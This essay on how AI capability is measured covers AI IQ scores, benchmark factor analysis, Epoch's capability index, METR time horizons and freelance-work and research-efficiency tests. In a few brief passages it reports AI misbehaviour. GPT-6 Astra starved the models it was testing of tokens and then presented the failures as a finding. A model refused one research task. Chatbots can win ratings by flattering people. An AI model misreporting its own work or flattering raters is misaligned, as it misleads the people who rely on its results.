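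Some of his choices are sensible. He limits how much a model can gain from benchmarks that are easy or likely to be contaminated, and he lowers the score of a model with missing results so that a company can't improve its position by leaving out a bad one. He also publishes the shape of the curves, though not the exact formulas or data. The site is a reasonable way to compare models without reading 12 tables. Other researchers combine benchmarks by statistical fitting rather than by hand, without needing to call the result an IQ.

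The benchmarks also become less useful as models approach the maximum score. Shea's abstract reasoning score comes from two sets of puzzles, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. In September 2026, ARC Prize, which runs them, lists OpenAI's GPT-6 at 98.5% and 95.0%. A better model could gain little on these puzzles, so a higher IQ would have to come from the other three groups or from a redrawn curve.

### Whether the test measures the same thing in a model

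Warne objected to AI IQs because a model's answers may not mean what a person's would. When psychologists compare two groups of people, the standard check for this problem is to test for measurement invariance, which means that the test measures the same thing in the same way in both groups.

They usually describe each part of a test with an equation:

score = a + b × ability + noise

The number a is the score of someone with average ability, and b is how much the score rises with ability. If the test is invariant, a and b are the same in both groups, so test-takers with equal ability have the same expected score whichever group they belong to.

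Suppose that a person of average ability scores 10 on a test, and each standard deviation of ability adds 3 points. A person who scores 16 is then two standard deviations above average, which is an IQ of 130. Now suppose that models have memorised many of the answers, so a model with the ability of an average person scores 16, and each standard deviation above that adds only 1 point. Reading that model's score from the human table would overstate its IQ by 30 points.

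In 2024, a blogger who writes as Cremieux tried to run this check. In *Nonhuman Intelligence*, Cremieux reports obtaining what were said to be the 26 matrix puzzles from a published study of people, putting them into words as Lott had done, and giving them to Claude 3 Opus fifty times. The people in the study had scored as the theory of g predicts. When Cremieux divided the puzzles into eight groups, a single factor explained the pattern of their scores very well, and each group had a loading between 0.77 and 0.90.

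The next step was to fit the same factor model to Claude's answers, but this was impossible because Claude gave almost the same answers every time, leaving almost no variation for a factor to summarise. Fifty runs of one AI model are more like one person taking a test fifty times than like fifty people taking it, so this result doesn't show that the test measures something different in Claude. The standard check needs answers from many different AI models rather than many runs of one.

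Cremieux then compared which puzzles were hard for Claude and for the people in the study. These people were in four groups, with different amounts of training in the rules behind such puzzles. A puzzle that was hard for one group tended to be hard for the others, but Claude's results on each puzzle were nearly unrelated to those of any group.

Claude had read descriptions of the puzzles while people saw pictures, so the wording might have changed which puzzles were hard. To check, Cremieux gave the written descriptions to 36 people on Discord. They struggled with the same puzzles as the people who saw pictures, but their results had a correlation of −0.08 with Claude's. This is the best part of the experiment because it rules out the simplest explanation for why Claude's results differed from people's.

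If Claude had solved the puzzles by the same steps as people, it should have failed mainly on the ones that people find hard. Its score may therefore not mean the same thing as a person's. Cremieux compares this to people seeing the answer key before a test, so that their scores reflect memory. Something similar happens when people retake a medical school admissions test. In a study that Cremieux cites, students' first scores correlated with intelligence and predicted their grades three years later, but their second scores correlated more with memory and didn't predict grades.

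However, the experiment used only 26 puzzles, so the measured correlation of −0.08 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.45 to 0.3. This excludes strong agreement between Claude and people on which puzzles are hard, but not weak agreement. The experiment also tested only one model, and newer models perform much better. A model that solves nearly every puzzle makes too few errors to show a clear order of difficulty, or one much different from ours, so repeating the experiment on GPT-5.6 would require harder puzzles.

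### The case against human tests for AI

More recent checks of this kind mostly concern personality and attitudes. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* reviews several; it is a position paper by Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), first released in 2025. In one check, models' answers to personality questionnaires didn't vary together as people's do. In another, from 2026, models' scores on questionnaires about sexism, racism and morality didn't match how the models behaved in related tasks.

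Sühr and colleagues argue that reading human traits into such scores mistakes what kind of thing is being tested. A heart-rate monitor strapped to a robot arm may show a number, they write, but the arm has no pulse, and nobody would declare the robot dead if the monitor showed zero. In their view, a test includes both its questions and the population its makers calibrated it on, and a language model doesn't belong to that population.

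A model can easily look human by accident on a personality questionnaire. These questionnaires often use a scale from 1 to 5. They also contain reversed items, so that agreeing with "I am talkative" raises a score and agreeing with "I am quiet" lowers it. A model that gives the same answer to everything therefore scores near the middle of the scale, which is close to the human average.

This argument works better for personality tests than for puzzles. A puzzle has a correct answer whoever solves it, and choosing the same option every time doesn't produce a score of 136 on a matrix test. GPT-5.6 really does solve the puzzles. Sühr and colleagues have a stronger case when they object, as Warne does, to inferring a general ability from its success on them.

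Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Psychometrics*, are more optimistic about using measures designed for people on AI systems. They gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and two versions of Meta's LLaMA a survey of 13 statements about Amazon's product recommendations. People's opinions about a technology's usefulness and its ease of use form two distinct clusters and predict whether people intend to use it. The models' answers mostly showed the same pattern, though LLaMA-2 failed one of the criteria, and the newer models resembled people more closely.

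Li and colleagues found the same lack of variation as Cremieux. Changing the models' randomness settings hardly helped, so they began each run by choosing one question at random and filling in a random answer. The model then answered the remaining questions one at a time, with its earlier answers included in the prompt. This produced plenty of variation, but it may also have created some of the structure. If the first answer is "strongly agree" on whether recommendations are enjoyable, the model will probably give enthusiastic answers to later questions to stay consistent with it.

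These results don't really conflict with the position paper. Language models learn from enormous amounts of text expressing people's opinions, so it isn't surprising that they can reproduce how opinions go together. Imitating a shopper's attitudes is different from having an ability, and Li and colleagues didn't test any abilities. But their study shows that the structure of a human test can sometimes carry over to a model, so researchers have to check each test rather than reject them all in advance.

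### What a score of 140 means

About one person in 260 has an IQ of 140 or more. A model that scores 140 on TrackingAI's public test solved about as many puzzles as such a person would, though usually from descriptions rather than pictures and without the 25-minute time limit. The same score on the offline test is better evidence that the model worked the answers out. Either score is an achievement that no model was close to in early 2024.

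With a person, we could then guess that they have a large vocabulary and learn quickly, but that guess is much less safe with a model. For Scientific American's 2023 article *I Gave ChatGPT an IQ Test. Here's What I Discovered*, a psychologist gave ChatGPT parts of a standard clinical IQ test. It defined words better than the scoring manual required and got the maximum score on general knowledge and on explaining what two things have in common. A year later, the stronger GPT-4 still couldn't solve most of Lott's matrix puzzles.

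We would also expect a person with an IQ of 140 to get easy questions right nearly every time. In November 2026, Google DeepMind released Humanity's First Exam, which tests models on simple everyday questions, repeated and slightly varied. The best models solved almost every type of question at least once, but none of the 18 models tested answered every repeat and variation correctly, as Techkoll's *Ingen av 18 AI-modeller svarade rätt varje gang i nytt Deepmind-test* (2026) reports. Most people would also slip somewhere under such a strict standard, but the exam measures consistency, which an average over seven attempts at a puzzle test hides.

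A score of 140 is most useful for comparing a model with other models, if they all took the same test under the same conditions. The conditions can affect the score more than the choice of model does. On ARC-AGI-3, a newer set of puzzles, GPT-6 Astra got 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard software and 99.9% with a different adapter between the model and the puzzles, according to EconoTimes (2026). Psychologists give everyone the same instructions and time limit to avoid differences caused by test conditions. AI testers haven't yet agreed on an equivalent for models.

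## Whether one number can summarise an AI system's abilities

We could learn much more from a model's score on a puzzle test if models that are good at puzzles also tended to be good at other things. In people, g summarises that tendency. To look for the same tendency in AI, researchers treat each model as a test-taker, collect many models' results on many benchmarks, and run the kind of factor analysis that psychologists run on people's test scores.

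### A common factor across models

The largest of these studies, *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), covered 591 models and 12 tests of reasoning, knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics. Models that did well on one test tended to do well on the rest. A general factor and a narrower one for knowledge and reading fitted the results. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), the general factor explained 65.6% of the variance. In people, the general factor, g, usually explains less than half.

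*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) analysed the results of 29 models on a collection of tasks called HELM and found three factors: comprehension, reasoning, and language modelling (predicting text). Comprehension explained the most, 33% of the variance that the tasks shared, and correlated at 0.51 with reasoning and 0.43 with language modelling. Abilities that correlate this much could easily share a general factor, so the two studies disagree less than they seem to. In 2024, Yangjun Ruan and colleagues analysed about 80 openly available models and found that a single component explained around 80% of the variance.

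Newer studies also found that one factor explains most of the variance in models' benchmark scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on 10 widely used benchmarks. One factor explained 75% of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading on it above 0.76. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports a higher share, 90%, for 19 models on five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, science and coding.

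The 90% of variance explained by the main component is less impressive than it looks. If every pair of the five tests had the same correlation r, the main component would explain (1 + 4r)/5 of the variance, which is 20% even when the tests are uncorrelated. The figure also depends on which tests are included. The same paper found a correlation of only 0.04 between HumanEval, a coding test, and MMLU-Pro, a test of difficult general knowledge that wasn't one of the five.

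AI models' benchmark scores have, if anything, predicted one another better than people's test scores do. So for benchmarks, Alfour seems wrong to claim that an AI's results on a few tasks don't predict its results on others the way a person's do.

### Why this factor may not be g

These samples mix small models with huge ones and old models with new ones. A developer who spends a hundred times as much on training usually gets a model that is better at almost everything, and this alone would produce a strong common factor.

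Something similar would happen if a psychologist tested children aged 5 to 15 together. Their scores in reading, arithmetic and throwing a ball would all correlate, mostly because older children are better at all three. Testers compare children of the same age to remove this effect. The equivalent for AI would be to compare models that cost about the same to train.

Suppose each benchmark score is the sum of two independent parts: an effect of the training budget, which is the same on every benchmark, and a skill specific to that benchmark. If the budget part has a variance of 9 and the specific part a variance of 1, any two benchmarks correlate at 9/(9 + 1) = 0.9. Among models with more similar budgets, the budget part might have a variance of only 1, and the correlation falls to 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5. Among models with identical budgets, it is zero. A researcher could therefore find a large common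 factor or none, depending on which models they sampled. This is much less of a problem with people's scores, because nobody's brain is a hundred times the size of anyone else's.

There is decent but incomplete evidence that training budgets produce the general factor. In the 591-model study, the factor rose with the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, but with diminishing returns, and size explained only 25% of the differences between models on that factor. In the 29-model study, comprehension correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of the parameter count, so size explained about half of the differences in comprehension. But parameter count is a poor measure of a training budget, because a developer can train a small model on far more text, and better methods can improve performance at the same size. Ruan and colleagues found that within a family of similarly trained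 models, the main components rose steadily with the logarithm of training compute, the amount of arithmetic done in training. Budget seems to me the most likely main cause only if it includes better methods as well as bigger computers.

The benchmarks may also overlap. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* treats the high loadings it reports as a weakness of current testing, since they suggest that many benchmarks measure the same thing. Adding a test that resembled the old ones would strengthen the factor without providing more information about what models can do.

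In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) argues that a word like "reasoning" gets its meaning partly from how reasoning relates to other abilities, such as memory. Psychologists have mapped those relations in people. Freiesleben would start from that map when testing language models, but accepts that reasoning may relate differently to a model's other abilities. Researchers can check this more easily in AI than in people, because they can give one model thousands of tasks, far more than a person would sit through.

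### The Epoch Capabilities Index

If benchmark scores mostly rise and fall together, a single index of them is a reasonable thing to calculate. The practical difficulty is that developers tested older models on easy benchmarks and test newer ones on hard ones, so few models have taken the same set. The research organisation Epoch AI deals with this in its Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI. Anson Ho and colleagues set out the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). As *Epoch AI*, a page of notes on the organisation, explains, the method is a form of item response theory. Whole benchmarks take the place of single questions:

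expected score = 1/(1 + exp(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

This is Rasch's formula with a slope added, because some benchmarks separate strong models from weak ones more sharply than others do. A computer adjusts the estimates of every model's ability and every benchmark's difficulty and slope together until the expected scores are as close as possible to the real ones.

Suppose an easy benchmark has a difficulty of 145 and a hard one 165, both with a slope of 0.1 (these numbers are invented). A model with an ability of 160 should score 82% on the easy benchmark and 38% on the hard one. So a model that took only the easy benchmark and got 82% receives the same ability estimate as one that took only the hard benchmark and got 38%. This works as long as enough other models took both benchmarks to show how much harder one is than the other.

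As with Rasch's scale, somebody has to choose the zero and the size of the unit. Epoch AI did so by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. Epoch's published table lists GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.29. If Epoch had picked 30 and 50 instead, GPT-5.5 Pro would have 61.29.

ECI scores fall in the same range as the IQs of very clever people, but they are calculated without any human results. An IQ of 150 means that about one person in 2,300 scores higher. A model with an ECI of 150 is as good at benchmarks as GPT-5, and a gain of ten points is half the distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5. Anthropic's ECI scores may not be comparable with Epoch's, because Anthropic runs its own version with hundreds of mostly private benchmarks, and too few results link the two versions.

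The estimates also get less precise at higher scores. Epoch's range for GPT-4o runs from 2 points below its score to 4 above, but for GPT-5.5 Pro it runs from 3 below to 9 above. This is probably because too few benchmarks are hard enough to rule out a much higher ability, as when a person gets nearly every question on a test right.

### Models with the same index score

Epoch gives each model one score, regardless of how long it is allowed to think. Its table lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 155.55 both with thinking turned off and with a thinking budget of 120,000 tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes). The score may therefore overstate what the model can do with thinking turned off.

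Models with similar scores can also have different strengths. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the overall index. It trailed by 164 to 167 on a version limited to software engineering, and scored a record 170 on the mathematics version. These gaps are fairly small, and someone who knew only the overall scores could have guessed the others reasonably well.

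A high index score doesn't guarantee that a model can do real work. Epoch's staff took 11 tasks from their own jobs, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles, and gave them to six models (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). They graded the results by the standard they expect of an employee, where 100% meant they could safely hand the task over to the model. In the October round, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%.

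A month later, Epoch tested six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two at the top of the ECI. *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes these two as level on the index. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six met the employee standard.

Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) point out in *We tried to automate Epoch* that a model scoring 65% may have met the easier requirements, so it isn't necessarily two-thirds of the way to doing the job. They say a manager would have sent back the models' work on every task. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing so few tokens that 22% of runs produced no answer, then reported the failures as a key finding about those models. Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch's style but still made a graphic too crowded to read easily. The models did better at coding and data analysis,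 where the goal was clear, than at tasks that needed judgment. Fable 5.1 had become good enough at simple charts that Epoch dropped that task from the study and now partly automates it.

Eleven tasks from one organisation are a small sample, but ability is also uneven across a broader set. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first overall on 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology, but calls it bad at software engineering. A company that mainly writes software might therefore prefer a model with a lower overall score.

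This unevenness is called jaggedness, and an index can be used to measure it. For one benchmark with 21 objectives, Epoch AI plots each model's score next to the score predicted from its ECI. The gap between the two scores shows how much better or worse the model is at that task than expected from its general level.

Some of an AI system's abilities are hard to turn into a benchmark. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) describes asking Fable 5.2 to turn a tiny keyboard into a game console. There were apparently no public instructions, but the model worked out how to control the lights and wrote six games on its first try. Mollick also asked it to recreate a famously hard literature course by the poet W. H. Auden. Its first version was accurate but joyless, and its second was a childish game about ringing bells. Fable fixed each problem within minutes of being told about it, but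 found none of them itself.

### IQ as the logarithm of compute

Altman's formula made intelligence the logarithm of resources but did not specify how many IQ points a tenfold increase in resources would add. A 2026 forum post estimates that it would add about 50 IQ points.

According to the post, the best models' benchmark scores climb slowly, then steeply, then level off near the maximum, in an S-shaped logistic curve. The climb from 10% to 90% takes six months to two years, and about a year on average. By the post's estimate, effective compute grows roughly tenfold in a year. Effective compute counts better methods as if they were extra computing power, so a method that gets the same result from half the arithmetic doubles it. A typical benchmark therefore goes from mostly failed to mostly solved as effective compute grows about tenfold.

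In item response theory, a person's chance of answering a question on an IQ test correctly follows the same S-shaped curve as their ability rises. The post estimates that going from a 10% to a 90% chance takes 25 to 70 or more IQ points, and roughly 50 on average. This is plausible, since in Rasch's formula the same change takes 4.4 units of ability, which is 66 IQ points if the standard deviation of ability is one unit and 33 if it is two. The post then treats the AI and human curves as equivalent, so if AI moves from 10% to 90% with a tenfold increase in compute, and a person does so with 50 more IQ points, the tenfold increase corresponds to 50 IQ points. The post allows a range of 25 to 100.

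Getting from an IQ of 100 to 1,000 would take 18 tenfold increases, at 50 points each. The author doubts that so many are available soon. Better processors might supply about five before they reach a physical limit on heat, and better algorithms about five more. Data centers already use around 1% of the world's electricity, so greater power use could add perhaps two without enormous economic growth. Good training data will also become harder to find once AI has learned what people have written. The author therefore projects an IQ of 300 to 500 in the early 2030s, mainly in mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers and so generate new training material.

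The post also estimates that the limit for anything built in the solar system is an IQ near 2,000. A swarm of computers that captured all the sun's energy might have 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more computing power than today's AI chips, which would add another 1,000 to 1,500 points. The estimate also includes some allowance for better algorithms. By this estimate, Bostrom's machine with an IQ of 6,455 is physically impossible.

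All of this depends heavily on the exchange rate. The table below starts from GPT-5.6's score of 136 on TrackingAI's offline test in July 2026. It assumes that effective compute keeps growing tenfold a year until IQ 300, and allows 30 further tenfold increases in total. The 17 in the top row is roughly how many points scores on that test have risen each year.

| IQ points per tenfold increase | Year AI reaches IQ 300 | IQ after 30 tenfold increases |
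|---|---|---|
| 17 | 2036 | 650 |
| 25 | 2033 | 890 |
| 50 | 2029 | 1,640 |
| 100 | 2028 | 3,140 |

The author considers the measured rate a lower bound because a jagged model keeps failing some questions that people find easy, which slows its passage through the human range. The author may be right, but is choosing an indirect estimate over the only direct one.

Equating the two climbs is the weakest step. A benchmark's mix of easy and hard questions stretches its curve, whereas the 50 IQ points are for a single question. The steepness of a curve also depends on how consistent the test-takers are, as Michell noticed about Rasch's scale. If models became more consistent, they would climb each curve over a smaller increase in compute, and the method would assign more IQ points to every tenfold increase, even if the models could solve no harder problems than before. The exchange rate also doesn't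 apply to people, since the brains of two people 50 IQ points apart don't differ tenfold in computing power. The author concedes this and suggests that the cleverer brain may be more efficient or may devote more of its neurons to abstract thought.

A reader of the post objected that benchmark curves get their shape from how people design benchmarks. Nobody releases a benchmark that models have already solved, designers try to make the difficulty last, and no score can pass 100%, so the curves would look much the same however fast AI was improving. The author replied that the curves are symmetrical and about equally wide only when plotted against the logarithm of compute. Plotted against compute itself, they would be lopsided, and later ones would be far wider, so the logarithm gives the simplest description.

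The reply is a good reason to use a logarithmic axis, but it doesn't justify equating a tenfold increase in compute with 50 IQ points. If designers aim for benchmarks that last about a year, and compute grows tenfold a year, the curves will span about one tenfold increase in compute. If compute grew a hundredfold a year, the same designers would produce curves twice as wide on that axis, and each tenfold increase would correspond to 25 IQ points instead of 50.

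The logarithm isn't the only simple description, either. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* defines a model's accuracy as one divided by its error in predicting text, and finds that accuracy grows as about the 1/20th power of compute. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies accuracy by 1.12, and doubling accuracy takes about a million times the compute. Over three tenfold increases, this power law raises accuracy from 1 to 1.41, while a logarithmic curve that starts at the same rate reaches 1.35. Few experiments could distinguish the two. Over 30 tenfold increases, the power law reaches 32 and the logarithm only 4.5. Accuracy at predicting text isn't intelligence, but the example shows that a good fit over a few years is weak evidence about a ceiling at the limits of physics.

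The dates are just as sensitive to feedback, where AI does the research on better algorithms. The forum post leaves this out of its basic extrapolation. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* gives a median guess of six tenfold increases in effective compute in the first year after AI takes over that research. That is more than the post expects from better algorithms in total, and at the post's conversion rate it would add 300 IQ points in a year. Developers could also use the gain to run more copies or run them faster, in which case it might not raise IQ at all.

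### What the famous proofs add

*AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. Mathematicians had been trying to prove it since 1859. If we read IQ as rarity, a proof that nobody else had found in that time suggests a "math IQ" above about 195, the top of the human scale. The forum post's line, started from 136 in July, gives only about 155 for November.

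This makes the slower rows of the table hard to believe for mathematics, but it doesn't refute the projection, in which mathematics is ahead of other subjects. A proof also can't confirm an IQ of 300, because there is no human population in which to count the people who could have found it.

Many attempts can also substitute for higher ability when a computer can check the answers. Suppose each copy of a model has a 1-in-2,000 chance of solving a problem. If 10,000 copies try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − 1/2,000)^10,000, or 99.3%. By the forum post's exchange rate, that problem is about 87 IQ points harder than one a single copy solves half the time. Real copies share blind spots, so they would gain less, but many copies can still solve problems that a single copy would almost always fail.

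The first version of the Riemann proof was 17.4 million lines long in Lean, a language in which computers can check proofs. Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten it to 76,000 lines. Because it could be cut by 99.6%, the original probably owed a good deal to labour as well as insight, and an IQ score does not measure labour separately. In the same month, every model in Hong's study still fell short of the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

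## Measuring AI by the work it can do

Most employers care less about a model's IQ than about which jobs they could give it. Researchers can measure that in ordinary units: the length of the tasks a model finishes, the share of paid projects it does well enough, the computing time it needs to match an expert, or how often it beats an opponent. "Twice as much" is more likely to be meaningful in these units than in IQ points.

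### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced this measure, estimated a horizon of about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, and found that the best models' horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

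To get the human times, METR pays experienced software engineers, machine-learning specialists and security experts to do the tasks as fast as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so times of one hour and four hours give √(1 × 4) = 2 hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, each model then makes six attempts at every task. Finally, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes, METR fits a curve that relates success to the logarithm of the human time:

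chance of success = 1/(1 + exp(−slope × (ln(horizon) − ln(human time))))

This is the formula behind Epoch's index, with the logarithm of the horizon in place of ability and the logarithm of the human time in place of difficulty. If the slope is 1 (an invented figure), the odds of success equal the horizon divided by the human time. A model with a four-hour horizon then has odds of 4 to 1 (an 80% chance) on a one-hour task and 1 to 4 (a 20% chance) on a 16-hour task.

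The horizon measures how long tasks take a human expert, not how long an AI works on its own. AI agents usually finish a task several times faster than a person. A model also doesn't have an even chance of success on every task as long as its horizon. For example, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Doing many short tasks in a row doesn't lengthen a model's horizon, because METR counts 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times.

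*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers. It found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, which is roughly tenfold a year, compared with a little over threefold at the old seven-month rate.

METR needed the harder tasks because models were solving nearly all the old ones. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports METR's estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon as about 12 hours, with a range from 5.3 to 66. The growth rate is more reliable than any one horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) treats the human times as uncertain instead of exact, and the doubling time changes by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But if the human times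 were all wrong by as much as one person's speed typically differs from another's, every horizon would move by a factor of 2.3, so 27 hours would become 12 or 62.

Hours have a true zero, so one horizon can be twice another, but that doesn't make the model with the longer horizon twice as intelligent. Suppose a model has a 7% chance of ruining a task in each hour's worth of work. It will get through about 9.6 hours' worth half the time, so that is its horizon. If the chance falls to 3.5%, the horizon rises to about 19.5 hours, even if the model has only become more careful and still can't do any single hour of work that was beyond it before. Carefulness is valuable, and arguably part of intelligence, but few people mean half as many mistakes when they say "twice as smart".

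Equal multiples of a time horizon aren't equal improvements either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks, without assuming that a task gets harder for AI by the same amount each time the time it takes a human doubles. Among tasks that take humans between about 2 and 30 minutes, the longer ones were hardly any harder for the models. A model therefore needs to improve much less to raise its horizon from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

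Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, makes the same complaint about every measure of AI capability, arguing that none is an interval scale and so none can show how fast AI is improving. He seems to be right, but this matters less to a manager who wants to know whether a model can take on a two-day programming job.

The method is hard to apply to tasks that people can't do. When every human attempt fails, METR has no successful times to average and must rely on an estimate. Even when some attempts succeed, leaving out the failures makes a task look quicker than it is, and ErnestScribbler found that accounting for them raised horizons by 28 to 47%. Nobody had ever solved the Navier–Stokes problem, so there was no human time to use.

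One could instead count the hours of a whole team. Genewein and colleagues describe superintelligence as exceeding large organisations of people rather than one person. A project that takes 100 people a year, at 2,000 hours each, would count as 200,000 hours. But 100 people working for a year aren't equivalent to one person working for 100 years, and mathematicians as a group hadn't solved Navier–Stokes either.

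Cost will be a problem well before that. If horizons double every 3.6 months, they would go from 27 hours to a 2,000-hour working year in about 22 months. METR would then have to employ several experts for a year to time a single task.

### The share of freelance projects

Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025) created the Remote Labor Index because high benchmark scores didn't show whether AI agents could do work that people pay for. The index contains 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, data analysis and video animation (Epoch AI, *Remote Labor Index*). Together they represent over 6,000 hours of professional work, or at least 25 hours each on average. Human graders compare the AI's result with one that a paid professional produced (The Decoder). The automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's.

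In October 2025, the best agent completed 6 of 240 projects, or 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* later reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. Some of that gain came from better software around the models, which gives them tools and manages their work. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, or about 99 projects.

The number of projects completed has a true zero, so it is meaningful to say that Fable 5.2 completed 16.5 times as many as the best agent of a year before. That doesn't make it 16.5 times as able, because doubling a low completion rate takes much less improvement than doubling a higher one. If every project were equally hard and Rasch's formula applied, going from 2.5% to 5% would take 0.7 units of ability, while going from 41.3% to 82.6% would take 1.9.

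After that, the score can't double again. An AI that only just matched the professionals on all 240 projects would score 100%, and so would one that did them all far better and in a minute. Harder projects would delay this, but the maximum would still be 100%, so the score can't show how far an AI surpasses the professionals.

No single person did all the projects, so the index doesn't compare AI with the smartest human. A freelancer who could work to a professional standard in 3 of the 23 fields would score about 13% if every field had the same number of projects. Fable 5.2 therefore probably scores higher than any individual would, though still far below 23 specialists working together.

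### Efficiency with experiments

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) compare AI with top experts by how much computing time each needs to get the same result on eight tasks from AI research. They also published a sample task that they didn't use, in which a researcher chooses web pages in nine languages to train a small language model to predict good text as well as possible.

The person or model being tested only designs experiments and interprets the results. A separate AI agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code and runs the experiments, which keeps programming skill out of the comparison. The agent isn't told whether it is working for a human or a model. Each attempt gets 40 hours on one H100, an Nvidia AI chip, within an overall limit of 120 hours. Time spent thinking doesn't count toward the 40 chip hours.

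Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford, and paid them to read up on the relevant research first. At least two experts tried each task, and the best attempt became the baseline. The score is then

compute multiplier = expert's chip hours to reach a result / model's chip hours to reach the same result

If the expert took 40 hours to get a result the model got in 20, the multiplier is 2. If the model took all 40 hours to get a result the expert had after 10, it is 0.25. Jaffe and Sherburn combine the tasks with a geometric mean, so a multiplier of 4 on one task and 0.25 on another average to 1.

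Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3. Chip hours have a true zero, so this is a real ratio between an AI and some very good people, and "more than twice as efficient" describes it accurately.

Jaffe and Sherburn also compared the final results of the same runs, scoring a simple, thoughtless solution as 0 and the best expert's as 1. Opus 5.5 averaged 1.14 on this scale, so it beat the experts by only 14% in final results, compared with 130% in efficiency. This gap is what one would expect if extra computing time brings diminishing returns. The choice of measure also changes how fast AI seems to be improving. Since December 2025, the compute multiplier of the best models has doubled every 3 months, while their final results have doubled only every 14.6 months.

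There were only eight tasks, and Opus 5.5 refused one. The multipliers often differed by orders of magnitude between tasks, and the 95% range for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.15 to 4.37. The best of two or three experts is also unlikely to be the best researcher in the world, and a stronger expert would have lowered the figure. But an average run cost $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with an expert, so a comparison by cost would have favoured the model far more.

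Neither the models nor the experts showed much originality on these tasks. Jaffe and Sherburn used an AI to check 540 of the models' final solutions against the published literature. None had a new major component, nor did any of the experts' solutions. The models were also worse than the experts at telling a real improvement from luck. The strongest experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs and then ignored any gain smaller than that, whereas Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

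### Elo ratings

In games, players can measure themselves against one another without any tasks to time or grade. The physicist Arpad Elo devised a rating system for chess in which the difference between two ratings predicts the result:

expected score = 1/(1 + 10^(−(own rating − opponent's rating)/400))

A win counts as 1 point and a draw as ½. Suppose a program rated 3,600 plays a champion rated 2,850. The difference of 750, divided by 400, is 1.875. Since 10^−1.875 is about 0.013, the program's expected score is 1/1.013, or about 0.987 per game. Over 100 games, the champion should get about 1.3 points, perhaps from two or three draws.

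After each game, the ratings change according to how surprising the result was:

new rating = old rating + K × (actual score − expected score)

For top chess players, K is 10. If the champion drew one game, they would gain 10 × (0.5 − 0.013) = 4.9 points.

Magnus Carlsen reached the highest chess rating of any person, 2,882, in 2014. The best programs are rated hundreds of points higher on computer chess lists, but they earn those ratings mainly by playing one another, so the two scales may not match exactly.

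Elo's formula is essentially Rasch's with an opponent in place of the question. It has the same arbitrary zero, so a player rated 3,000 isn't twice as good as one rated 1,500. A single rating also can't describe players who beat one another in a circle, as rock, paper and scissors do.

Websites rate chatbots in a similar way by asking people which of two answers they prefer. A model can then gain points either by being right or by flattering people.

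### Human test-takers, ceilings and other tasks

| Measure | Does it need human test-takers? | Does it have a ceiling? | Does it carry over to other tasks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Yes, for tasks of every length | In practice, the longest task testers can time people on | Only partly |
| Remote Labor Index | Yes, to produce the work that graders compare with the AI's | 100% | To some freelance work |
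| TasteVal | Yes, but only for the starting point | Each task's best possible result, far above the experts' | Uncertain |
| Elo rating | No | Perfect play | No |

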